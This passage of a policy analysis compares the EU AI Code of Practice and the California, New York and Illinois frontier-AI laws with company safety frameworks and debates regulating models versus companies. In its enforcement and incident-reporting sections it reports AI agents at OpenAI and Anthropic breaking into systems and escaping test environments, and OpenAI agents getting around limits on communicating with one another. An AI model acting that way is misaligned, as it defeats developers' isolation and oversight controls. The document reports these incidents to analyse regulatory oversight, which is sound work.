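Most of the company-wide clauses resemble older material. The drafters name a few of their sources, including RAND's report on securing model weights and the Whistleblower Directive, but resemblance alone does not prove that they copied the others.

| Clause | Counterpart in earlier company frameworks | Counterpart in standards or EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Framework with risk tiers | Capability thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | The general risk-management standard ISO 31000, which goes from identifying risks to treating them |
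| Yearly check | Anthropic's outside review of compliance | Audits under management standards such as ISO 27001 |
| Security Goal | Anthropic's ASL-3 standard | RAND's level 3, and the Act's cybersecurity duty |
| Four responsibilities | Anthropic's officer, OpenAI's advisory group | The three lines model |
| Non-retaliation | Anthropic's policy from October 2024, OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | The Whistleblower Directive |
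| Incident deadlines | None in the frameworks of 2023 and 2024 | Articles 55 and 73 of the Act |

The influence of ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, is easiest to see in the Code's glossary. ISO 31000 defines risk management as coordinated activities to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk. The glossary (Samwald et al.) defines systemic risk management in almost the same words, and the activities are still directed at an organisation.

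The companies had more influence on the parts of the Code about models. They had invented capability thresholds for AI, and the Code turned these into compulsory tiers for signatories. For the parts about a company's internal organisation, the drafters relied much more on practices that banks, manufacturers and their regulators had developed long before. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard that could shape global expectations of frontier developers.

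### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 signatories to the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller companies such as Aleph Alpha and Cohere. Some of the smaller companies probably have no model with systemic risk, so the Safety and Security chapter would not affect them yet.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. The choice is slightly odd, given how little xAI publishes about its governance. By signing, it accepted Measure 8.3, though it has no public whistleblowing policy. Since publishing one is only an indicator, xAI has not clearly broken its word.

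Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not signatories either. Article 55 still applies to any of these companies that puts a model with systemic risk on the European market. The AI Office can assess a signatory against the Code it has accepted, while a company that has not signed has to persuade the Office that its own methods are good enough.

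### Enforcement in 2026

The duties on providers had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In July, just before enforcement could begin, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their agents. Both had briefed the Commission by the end of that month, according to The Financial Express.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach until then as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that week that the requests were the first use of the new powers.

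Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety, and about twenty had received questions on copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* adds that she confirmed OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms were among the recipients. The safety questions covered three subjects:

- **Security.** This included how companies protect models from people and from other AI, and, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.
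- **Outside evaluation.** The Commission enclosed guidance on how companies should arrange it.
- **Monitoring.** Companies had to explain how they watch a model once it is on the market.

The security questions are mostly about the company, and the other two are mostly about models. Published accounts mention no question about who holds responsibility for risk or how companies treat staff who report it. The Commission may have asked such questions without disclosing them, but Commitment 8 does not seem to have been its priority.

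On 9 October the European Commission called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts, to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin, who relays the report without having verified it, both companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient.

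On 6 November, ECO reports, the Commission sent the two companies further questions about the incidents themselves, asking how many there had been, which models were involved, and which had happened in Europe. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* dates the companies' replies to 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

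Short of a fine, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a company's model directly if the company's answers are not enough, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the maximum fine for poor safeguards is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

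How far any case gets may depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, since the agents escaped during tests. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act therefore doesn't cover the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around this by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 supports that argument because the systemic risks that providers must assess include those from developing a model.

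Company-wide duties could also help. OpenAI and Anthropic already had advanced models on the European market in the summer of 2026, so they had already triggered these duties, whatever the status of the model in a particular test. If a company's agent isolation or logging was inadequate, the Commission could argue that the same weakness endangered the models the company was already selling. The Commission would still have to connect the weakness to a systemic risk from one of those models, because Article 55 contains no general duty to run a careful laboratory.

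## How far California, New York and Illinois copied the frameworks

California was the first US state to turn a developer's own safety framework into a legal obligation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). New York and Illinois later passed laws with mostly the same wording.

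SB 53 leaves most of the substance to the companies. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten listed topics, and the state can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow its own framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for members of the state Assembly, calls this a "very light-touch approach" and notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose.

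### Who SB 53 covers

The statute, reproduced in the AGORA database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

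Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. It must also avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Only large developers need a framework, and only they face the law's civil penalties.

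The trigger therefore depends on both the model and the company. Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the law should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small developers can build influential and risky models. They also quoted the expert report for Newsom, in which Bommasani and colleagues warned against generic thresholds based on a developer's properties, which could miss small developers and catch large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

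SB 53 does not cover a bank with billions in revenue unless it trains a frontier model. But a company with little revenue has no duty under the law to publish a framework, however dangerous its model is.

It is also hard for outsiders to tell which companies the law covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. But developers often keep their training computation secret, so others may have passed the threshold. xAI may also qualify as large, since the law adds the revenue of affiliates and xAI merged with the social network X in 2025. New models have probably changed the list since January.

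### The ten topics

The next table sorts the ten topics by what an inspector would have to look at, the same test used for the companies' frameworks.

| What the framework must describe | Mainly about |
|---|---|
| 1. Using national and international standards and industry best practice | The company |
| 2. Setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and checking models against them | Models |
| 3. Applying safeguards based on those checks | Models |
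| 4. Reviewing the results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company | Models |
| 5. Using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards | Models |
| 6. Keeping the framework up to date | The company |
| 7. Protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering | The company |
| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | The company |
| 9. Setting up internal governance to make sure all this happens | The company |
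| 10. Managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight | Both |

By this count, five topics are entity-level, four are model-level and one is both. Some of these choices are debatable. Topic 4 is a decision that managers make, so it could count as entity-level. Topics 1 and 6 are about maintaining a document, and leaving them out would reduce the entity-level count to three. On any of these counts, the list is far from purely model-level. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a law firm's briefing for clients, describes the required framework as "enterprise-wide".

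The number of topics is a poor guide to how much a company has to do. A developer could cover internal governance in a paragraph and spend most of the document on thresholds and tests. The law requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a brief or vague approach is probably lawful if the company describes it honestly and follows it.

The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe each redaction as far as it can and keep the full text for five years.

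### Reports to the state

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. An earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments of internal models public, but lawmakers dropped that requirement in their last amendments, on 5 September 2025. The trade groups still objected that the state would hold information that hackers and foreign governments would want.

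Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
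- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

This list is narrow. The theft of a model's weights would not clearly trigger a report if nobody had yet been hurt. Most of the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 would not clearly trigger one either, since they caused no reported deaths or injuries. The deception clause might cover OpenAI's agents, which got around limits on communicating with one another in a test that was not designed to elicit deception, but only if this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The EU Code, by contrast, covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

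### What SB 53 gives employees

The biggest change for employees is indirect. A large frontier developer that skips a safety test required by its legal framework now breaches state law, not just its own promise. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or to a superior, and the Institute for Law & AI concludes that this covers breaches of SB 53.

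The law also gives special rights to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, even if the company has broken no law. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them.

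If a covered employee sues, she must first show that her report probably contributed to how the company treated her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order the company to stop that treatment while the case continues and, if she wins, make it pay her legal fees. None of the companies' own policies gives employees comparable rights.

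Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. On paper, the monthly updates go further than Anthropic's or OpenAI's own channel.

### Who counts as a covered employee

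Most criticism of these clauses concerns the definition of a covered employee. The Institute for Law & AI thinks courts may have to settle what it means. A broad reading covers anyone who works on information security, because stolen weights can lead to a critical safety incident, while a narrow reading covers only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks.

SB 53 does not protect contractors unless a court decides that a long-term, full-time contractor is really an employee. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's protections in the September amendments. This is a serious gap because developers often hire outsiders to attack their models and test them for dangerous abilities. Employees of outside testing companies are not protected either.

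Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton University, raised similar objections in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* a few weeks after Newsom signed the law. Luskin (2025) argued that a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is arbitrary and hard to prove, and that a company's lawyers would use each qualification to narrow the law. She contrasted the law with the Dodd-Frank Act, which has no monetary threshold for protection against retaliation. The institute adds that a warning about 49 expected deaths might not qualify, and that New York's existing whistleblower law covers a danger to even one person.

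Luskin is right about warnings of danger, but these limits matter much less for reports that a company has broken the law. An engineer outside the safety team can still report that the company failed to follow its framework, and section 1102.5 protects her whatever her job. She has less protection if she thinks a model is dangerous but the company followed its framework exactly.

The institute also found that the law sets different standards of belief for using the anonymous channel and for protection from retaliation. A covered employee may use the channel if she reports in good faith, but the law protects her only if she had "reasonable cause to believe" her report. She could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity by accident, and have no claim under the new section if the company punished her. The state can fine a company only up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation,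 although an employee could still sue for damages.

The trade groups criticised the clauses from the other side, arguing that existing labour law already protected AI workers who reported illegal acts or unsafe working conditions, and that a special rule for one industry would cause confusion. They also warned that researchers often disagree about what counts as dangerous. That last point is fair, but it is also the best argument for the clause, because if a danger is new, the company may not be breaking any law, and the older statutes would not help an employee who reported it.

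### New York

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was quite different from SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it would have banned the release of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after lawmakers had agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

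The amended act, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the Assembly's print of the amendments, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the definitions, the revenue test and the ten framework topics are almost identical to California's. New York departs from California in several ways:

- Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic.
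- They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.
- The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
- Large developers must file a statement every two years that names their main owners and a contact person, and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, including additional reporting requirements.

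The office will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed. This should make it clearer which companies the laws cover, at least among those that acknowledge they qualify.

New York's amended act has no whistleblower section. This matters less than it would in California, because New York's general law already protects contractors and people who report a substantial danger to public health or safety. But the act does not require developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel or to tell their directors what staff have reported.

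### Illinois and its auditors

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027, but developers do not need a framework until 1 January 2028. The act covers the same ten topics as New York's law, carries the same maximum penalties, and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

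Its main addition is a yearly audit, also from 2028. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor to check whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on frameworks, including the duty to follow its own framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no notes.

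The auditor's report must describe any material deviation and recommend improvements. It must also assess internal controls, including how the company has designated and empowered the senior staff responsible for carrying out the rules. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

This audit goes much further than the yearly outside review in Anthropic's policy, but like that review, it measures a company mainly against standards that the company wrote. In *Show Your Work* (2026), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes the audit's purpose as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards". A company that had promised very little could therefore receive a clean report.

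The Illinois act's clause on the anonymous reporting channel repeats California's almost word for word, including the monthly and quarterly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists enhanced internal reporting for whistleblowers among the act's distinctive features. Illinois left out California's special rules on evidence and legal fees. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the act also bars private lawsuits brought under it, so an employee would have to rely on other law, such as the state's general Whistleblower Act, which lawmakers amended at the same time.

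### Duty by duty

The table compares the three laws with the company-wide duties in the frameworks as they stood when California passed SB 53. "Strengthened" means the state added something to the duty, often just the power to enforce it.

| Duty in the companies' frameworks | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow it | Strengthened: the state can seek penalties | Strengthened: also "in detail" | Strengthened, from 2028 |
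| Publish and explain changes | Copied | Copied | Copied |
| Keep a responsible officer | Weakened: describe internal governance | Weakened | Weakened, but auditors assess senior staff |
| Board approval of changes | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Anonymous channel for staff | Strengthened: monthly updates | Absent | Strengthened: monthly updates |
| Non-retaliation | Strengthened: covered employees can sue | Absent, but general state law applies | Strengthened: a legal ban |
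| Limits on non-disparagement agreements | Weakened: protects reports to authorities, not public criticism | Absent | Weakened, as in California |
| Security programme | Weakened: describe how unreleased weights are safe | Weakened | Weakened |
| Procedures for emergencies | Strengthened: report within 15 days | Strengthened: 72 hours | Strengthened: 72 hours |
| Assess risks from internal use | Strengthened: summaries to the state | Strengthened | Strengthened |
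| Outside review of compliance | Absent | Absent | Strengthened: yearly and public |
| Prepare for a pause in training | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Some of the "weakened" entries could become stronger in practice. For example, SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, but a developer that promised protection against criminal gangs in its legal framework would have to provide it. Duties marked "absent" would bind a company only if it chose to put them in its legal framework.

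### Requiring an officer and requiring a description

None of the three states requires developers to have an officer. A law that did would create the post, list its duties and perhaps protect the person who held it. Under topic 9, a developer has to describe how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices", and it could describe an officer, a committee or the chief executive's responsibilities.

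California's law requires a company to keep the promises in its current framework and explain any changes, but it allows the company to weaken those promises. If Anthropic promised in its legal framework to have a Responsible Scaling Officer and then left the post empty, California could seek a penalty. But Anthropic could lawfully abolish the post by changing the framework and publishing its reasons within 30 days. The EU Code is stricter because signatories must assign responsibility for risk at every level of the organisation.

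The closest thing to a required post in New York or Illinois is the contact person named in a developer's disclosure statement. This person must answer the state's questions about the law but need not have any power inside the company. Illinois's auditors may have more effect, because their public report would reveal that a company had made nobody senior responsible, and many boards would rather appoint someone.

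California had considered a firmer approach in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, and required audits to assess how developers had designated and empowered them. Illinois adopted this audit requirement in nearly the same words two years later.

### Did the states copy the companies?

The states borrowed from one another. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended RAISE Act as closely tracking SB 53. New York's law also contains a cross-reference left over from California's. In California, the duty to send summaries on internal use is in the section on transparency, and the clause that keeps those summaries secret refers to that section. New York moved the duty to its next section, on reporting, but its secrecy clause still refers to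 the section on transparency.

Similar content alone doesn't show that California based its law on the companies' frameworks, because lawmakers and companies could both have drawn on older rules for dangerous industries. The best evidence that it did is the Legislature's finding that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice". Lawmakers wanted to make this compulsory and consistent because not all developers were providing enough information.

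The wording of SB 53 also suggests borrowing. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk, which is close to Anthropic's description of its 2023 policy. The similarity is not conclusive, because European data protection law has long required "technical and organisational measures". The bill's vocabulary also moved closer to the companies' as it was amended. According to the version summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the bill originally called for a "safety and security protocol" that described testing procedures "in specific detail". In September 2025 this became a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the developer "approaches" the topics it covers.

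Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told lawmakers that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches. Anthropic had an interest in describing the bill this way, because a law based on existing practice would require little change from it and would bind its less careful competitors. It openly warned that without the law, developers might face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes. But three advocacy groups, rather than the companies, sponsored the bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

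SB 1047 is a useful comparison because it went well beyond what the companies were doing. The Future of Privacy Forum lists its most controversial provisions:

- the ability to shut a model down completely;
- safety protocols and security in place before training began;
- yearly independent audits;
- a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents;
- penalties of up to 10 per cent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones.

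SB 53 passed without any of them. Earlier drafts included audits from 2030 and a maximum penalty of $10 million, but the September amendments removed the audits and cut the maximum to $1 million. That is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million. California's law ended up close to the companies' existing practice partly as a compromise, after a much more demanding bill had failed.

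Some similarities between the state laws and the frameworks may come from older law rather than copying. A legislator who had never read a safety framework would probably still have thought of whistleblower rights, incident reports and audits. Since the 1990s, American regulators have required chemical plants to analyse hazards in writing, investigate incidents, plan for emergencies and audit their own compliance. SB 53's whistleblower section builds directly on California's Labor Code, including the rule that makes the employer prove its case by clear and convincing evidence. Its phrase "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" closely follows a federal law that protects civil servants who speak out.

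She would have been much less likely to think of thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the theft of unreleased weights, or a model that gets around oversight while its developer uses it internally. Those ideas came from the companies and the researchers around them, so the model-level topics are the clearest cases of copying. As with the EU Code, most of the company-wide duties are older than the frameworks, which had borrowed some of them. The requirement for internal governance practices is too general to trace to a source.

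The laws may also have influenced the frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic made its updates to the board on reported breaches quarterly, as SB 53 requires. It might have done so anyway, since its first policy had used the same interval, but the timing is consistent with SB 53 having prompted the change.

### Breaches, and a second document at Anthropic

In California, New York and Illinois, only the state's attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its framework. Such a case would depend on what the company had promised, which is often unclear.

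In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it launched with a "high" rating for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it had meant to require them only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

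This defence is awkward because it lets a company benefit from its own ambiguous writing. The law exempts misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no similar exemption for failing to follow a framework, so a court might hold OpenAI to the plain meaning of its text. Still, a company that expects such lawsuits has a good reason to write less or more vaguely, and a duty to describe its "approach" leaves plenty of room for both.

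In December 2025, Anthropic responded to SB 53 by publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal commitments and keeping the RSP as its voluntary policy. The law broadened what Anthropic put in writing, because the new framework covers cyberattacks, which are part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk but have no capability threshold in the RSP.

The separation also means that a promise in the RSP is not automatically enforceable. When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, California would have required it to publish a justification only if the same promise was in its compliance framework. Anthropic still may not mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in the RSP, but openly changing a promise does not break that rule.

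The same question applies to the bioweapon filters that Anthropic left off for contractors. The filters stayed off until April 2026, more than three months after SB 53 took effect. If Anthropic was a large frontier developer at the time and its compliance framework promised those filters for that kind of use, the attorney general could argue that it broke the law. If only the RSP promised them, Anthropic broke its own policy but probably not the law.

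The same distinction matters to employees. Anthropic has promised not to punish a researcher who reports that it ignored a rule in the RSP. If the compliance framework contains the same rule, the Labor Code also protects her. She would have to compare the two documents before reporting to know which protections she has.

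## What these duties imply for regulating models or companies

SB 53 gives a researcher rights only if her employer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The law would not apply to a company that built an equally capable model with less computation, however much it spent or however badly it guarded its work.

Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose that a law on frontier AI apply to the large companies that develop it, whatever the size of any particular model. The law could still include rules about models, but within a broader effort to address all of a company's risky activities.

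### The case for covering companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin with SB 1047, a California bill that used the same figure of 10^26 operations and that Newsom vetoed in 2024. No research had shown that models become dangerous at that point. The bill's supporters mostly defended the figure as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4 and Claude 3. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often rely on rough proxies, but think this one is getting worse.

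Their main evidence is o1, which OpenAI released in the month of the veto. The company had used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason before answering, and it does better on many tasks when given more computing power to answer. A far smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. A law that counts only training computation ignores the computation a model uses to answer, which may matter as much.

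Training computation is also hard to count. A legislature would have to decide whether to include the computation that generates synthetic training data, and whether to count a failed run twice when the developer restarts it. If models keep learning after release, it would have to say when training ends. The most awkward case is a developer that uses a covered model to discover a much more efficient method, then trains a new model that falls below the threshold. Two states with laws that look the same could settle these questions differently and so cover different models.

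A law could instead use dangerous capabilities as its threshold, as the companies' frameworks do. But a developer would then become subject to the law by finding such a capability, so it would have a reason not to look for one. GovAI saw much the same incentive in Anthropic's old policy.

Some dangers do not come from a model, so rules about how a developer handles its models would not cover them. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine one company that guards a powerful training method so badly that a foreign adversary steals it, and another whose poor vetting lets in an employee who sabotages its safety systems. A company might also secretly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such things.

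The difference between how American law treats medicines and banks helps to explain the proposal. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators also supervise the bank. AI looks more like banking in this respect. When Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for contractors, a company setting created the risk without any change in the models.

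Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger is $1 billion a year spent on developing advanced AI, including planned spending for the current year. They expect it to need fewer updates than a computing threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and legislators without technical training can follow a company's spending. A high figure would also exempt start-ups and let a small regulator concentrate on a few companies.

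A company trigger also makes it easier to tell when a report is due. If a law requires a report for each new model, someone has to decide when a modified model counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that covered companies report at regular intervals on major new abilities in anything they are training, storing or using, and report in between if they make a decision likely to add substantial risk. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which began seven months after the paper, follow much the same pattern. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because Anthropic still has to judge whether a new model is "significantly" more capable to know whether extra analysis is due.

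### Objections, and the case for a model trigger

One objection Ball and Ramakrishnan raise to their own proposal is that a developer could split its spending among several subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. They answer that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few companies at the frontier, such a split would be obvious.

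They have a harder time answering the objection that their law would cover too few developers. Dangerous abilities may spread until a cheap model well behind the frontier can help someone make a biological weapon, and its developer might never spend close to $1 billion. They admit they have no very good answer for such developers, though they think frontier companies would still need their own rules.

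The strongest argument for model triggers is that the danger comes from what a model can do, so legal duties should depend on the model. The trade groups that cited DeepSeek against SB 53's revenue test made this argument, and Bommasani and colleagues raised a similar concern about small developers.

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a federal law that keeps the threshold of 10^26 training operations. ARI concedes that computation is an imperfect proxy, since better methods may let models trained with less of it catch up. But only the largest training runs reach the threshold today, so it limits the law to frontier models. ARI wants the regulator to review the threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. This approach would keep regulation tied to models even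 as computation becomes a worse proxy.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would probably reply that a definition based on capabilities rewards developers who avoid testing. But under ARI's plan, government examiners would also test the models, which weakens that objection.

A computing threshold also has a practical advantage, because a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before starting it. The $1 billion figure, by contrast, depends on what counts as spending on advanced AI, and the sample definition depends partly on whether a company aims at "reasoning capabilities comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". Lawyers could dispute both a company's aims and how to treat failed training runs.

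Ball and Ramakrishnan think a hybrid law, in which developing a certain kind of model triggers company-wide duties, could be a sensible intermediate step towards a law triggered by characteristics of the company itself, though regulators would still face the difficulty of counting training compute. The EU Code takes roughly this hybrid approach, as do the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which add a revenue test.

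### What the frameworks add to the argument

Supporters of company-wide regulation can point out that companies adopted such duties before any law required them. Anthropic has had a responsible officer since 2023 and an anonymous channel since at least 2024, and neither has obviously held back its business. These duties have also lasted better than the thresholds. Anthropic rewrote its research threshold twice in 2026 but did not change the officer's duties, which fits the claim that companies change more slowly than their models. But Anthropic also dropped some company-wide promises, such as keeping its finances ready for a pause, and the others may have survived because they were easy to keep.

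A hypothetical company spends $2 billion a year on AI and has found a training method so efficient that none of its models has needed 10^26 operations to train. It sells little and uses its models mainly for its own research. It guards the method poorly, so a thief could use it to build dangerous models elsewhere.

The three state laws would impose no duties on this company, but the $1 billion trigger would cover it. An officer, a reporting channel and a programme against insider threats would work as well there as at Anthropic, since none of them depends on the size of a model. The frameworks are less useful for protecting the method, because their commitments mostly concern protecting weights. A legislator could borrow most of the other measures but would have to write the most important rule, on protecting the method, almost from scratch.

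Good evidence also supports the view that the choice of trigger hardly matters. The EU and three states have attached company-wide duties to a model trigger with little drafting difficulty. The largest developers will nearly always have a model above the threshold. The state laws also cover any company that *has trained* such a model, so a developer that moves on to smaller, more efficient models stays covered. This solves much of the problem of a large model being used to develop a small one.

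It doesn't help with a company that has never crossed the threshold, like the imaginary one. Such companies may be rare, since the people most likely to find a powerful method tend to work where they have plenty of computing power to test ideas. But outsiders cannot tell how rare they are, because developers often keep secret how much computation they use for training.

A sceptic would say the frameworks show only that companies accept duties they have written themselves. Anthropic narrowed its rule on insiders days before declaring that it met the rule, and OpenAI answered an alleged breach by pointing to its own ambiguous wording. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its safety commitments in the past two years, with no outside standard to prevent this. The imaginary company could likewise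 publish a framework about weights and leave out the method it was neglecting.

However, companies have accepted a few duties that outsiders wrote. OpenAI agreed to the attorneys general's conditions on its safety committee, and signatories of the EU Code accepted a chapter that favours an independent risk executive. In return, OpenAI could go ahead with its restructuring, and the signatories gained an easier way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A legislature therefore has some reason to expect companies to accept rules it writes, at least where they would lose something by refusing.

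A spending trigger would also miss a small team that found the same method. Ten people with a budget of $50 million would fall far below the $1 billion threshold, and their models would fall below 10^26 operations. The European Commission might cover them by designating their model as a systemic risk, but only if they put it on the European market and the Commission heard about it.

### Federal proposals in December 2026

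Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described the states moving ahead without one. Members of Congress, companies and advocates had produced several rival plans, three of which combine a fact about models with the company's revenue or spending.

| Proposal | Trigger | Main duties about models | Main duties about the company |
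|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft (June) | Developing frontier models, with revenue above $500 million | A report on each new model | Framework, outside audits, no retaliation |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | A model past 10^26 operations, with higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | A report on each new model; emergency suspension | Framework, yearly audit, outside judgment of governance |
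| OpenAI's blueprint (June) | Not defined | Federal tests before release | Audits of internal controls and governance |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Developing the most powerful models | Tests; suspension by a judge | Evaluation of the developer, security programme |
| ARI's plan | A model past 10^26 operations and $100 million a year spent on training | Federal tests against minimum standards | Named officer, standing examiners |
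| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (2025) | Employing or contracting people | None | No retaliation |
| White House accord (September) | Signing it | Not its focus | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee |

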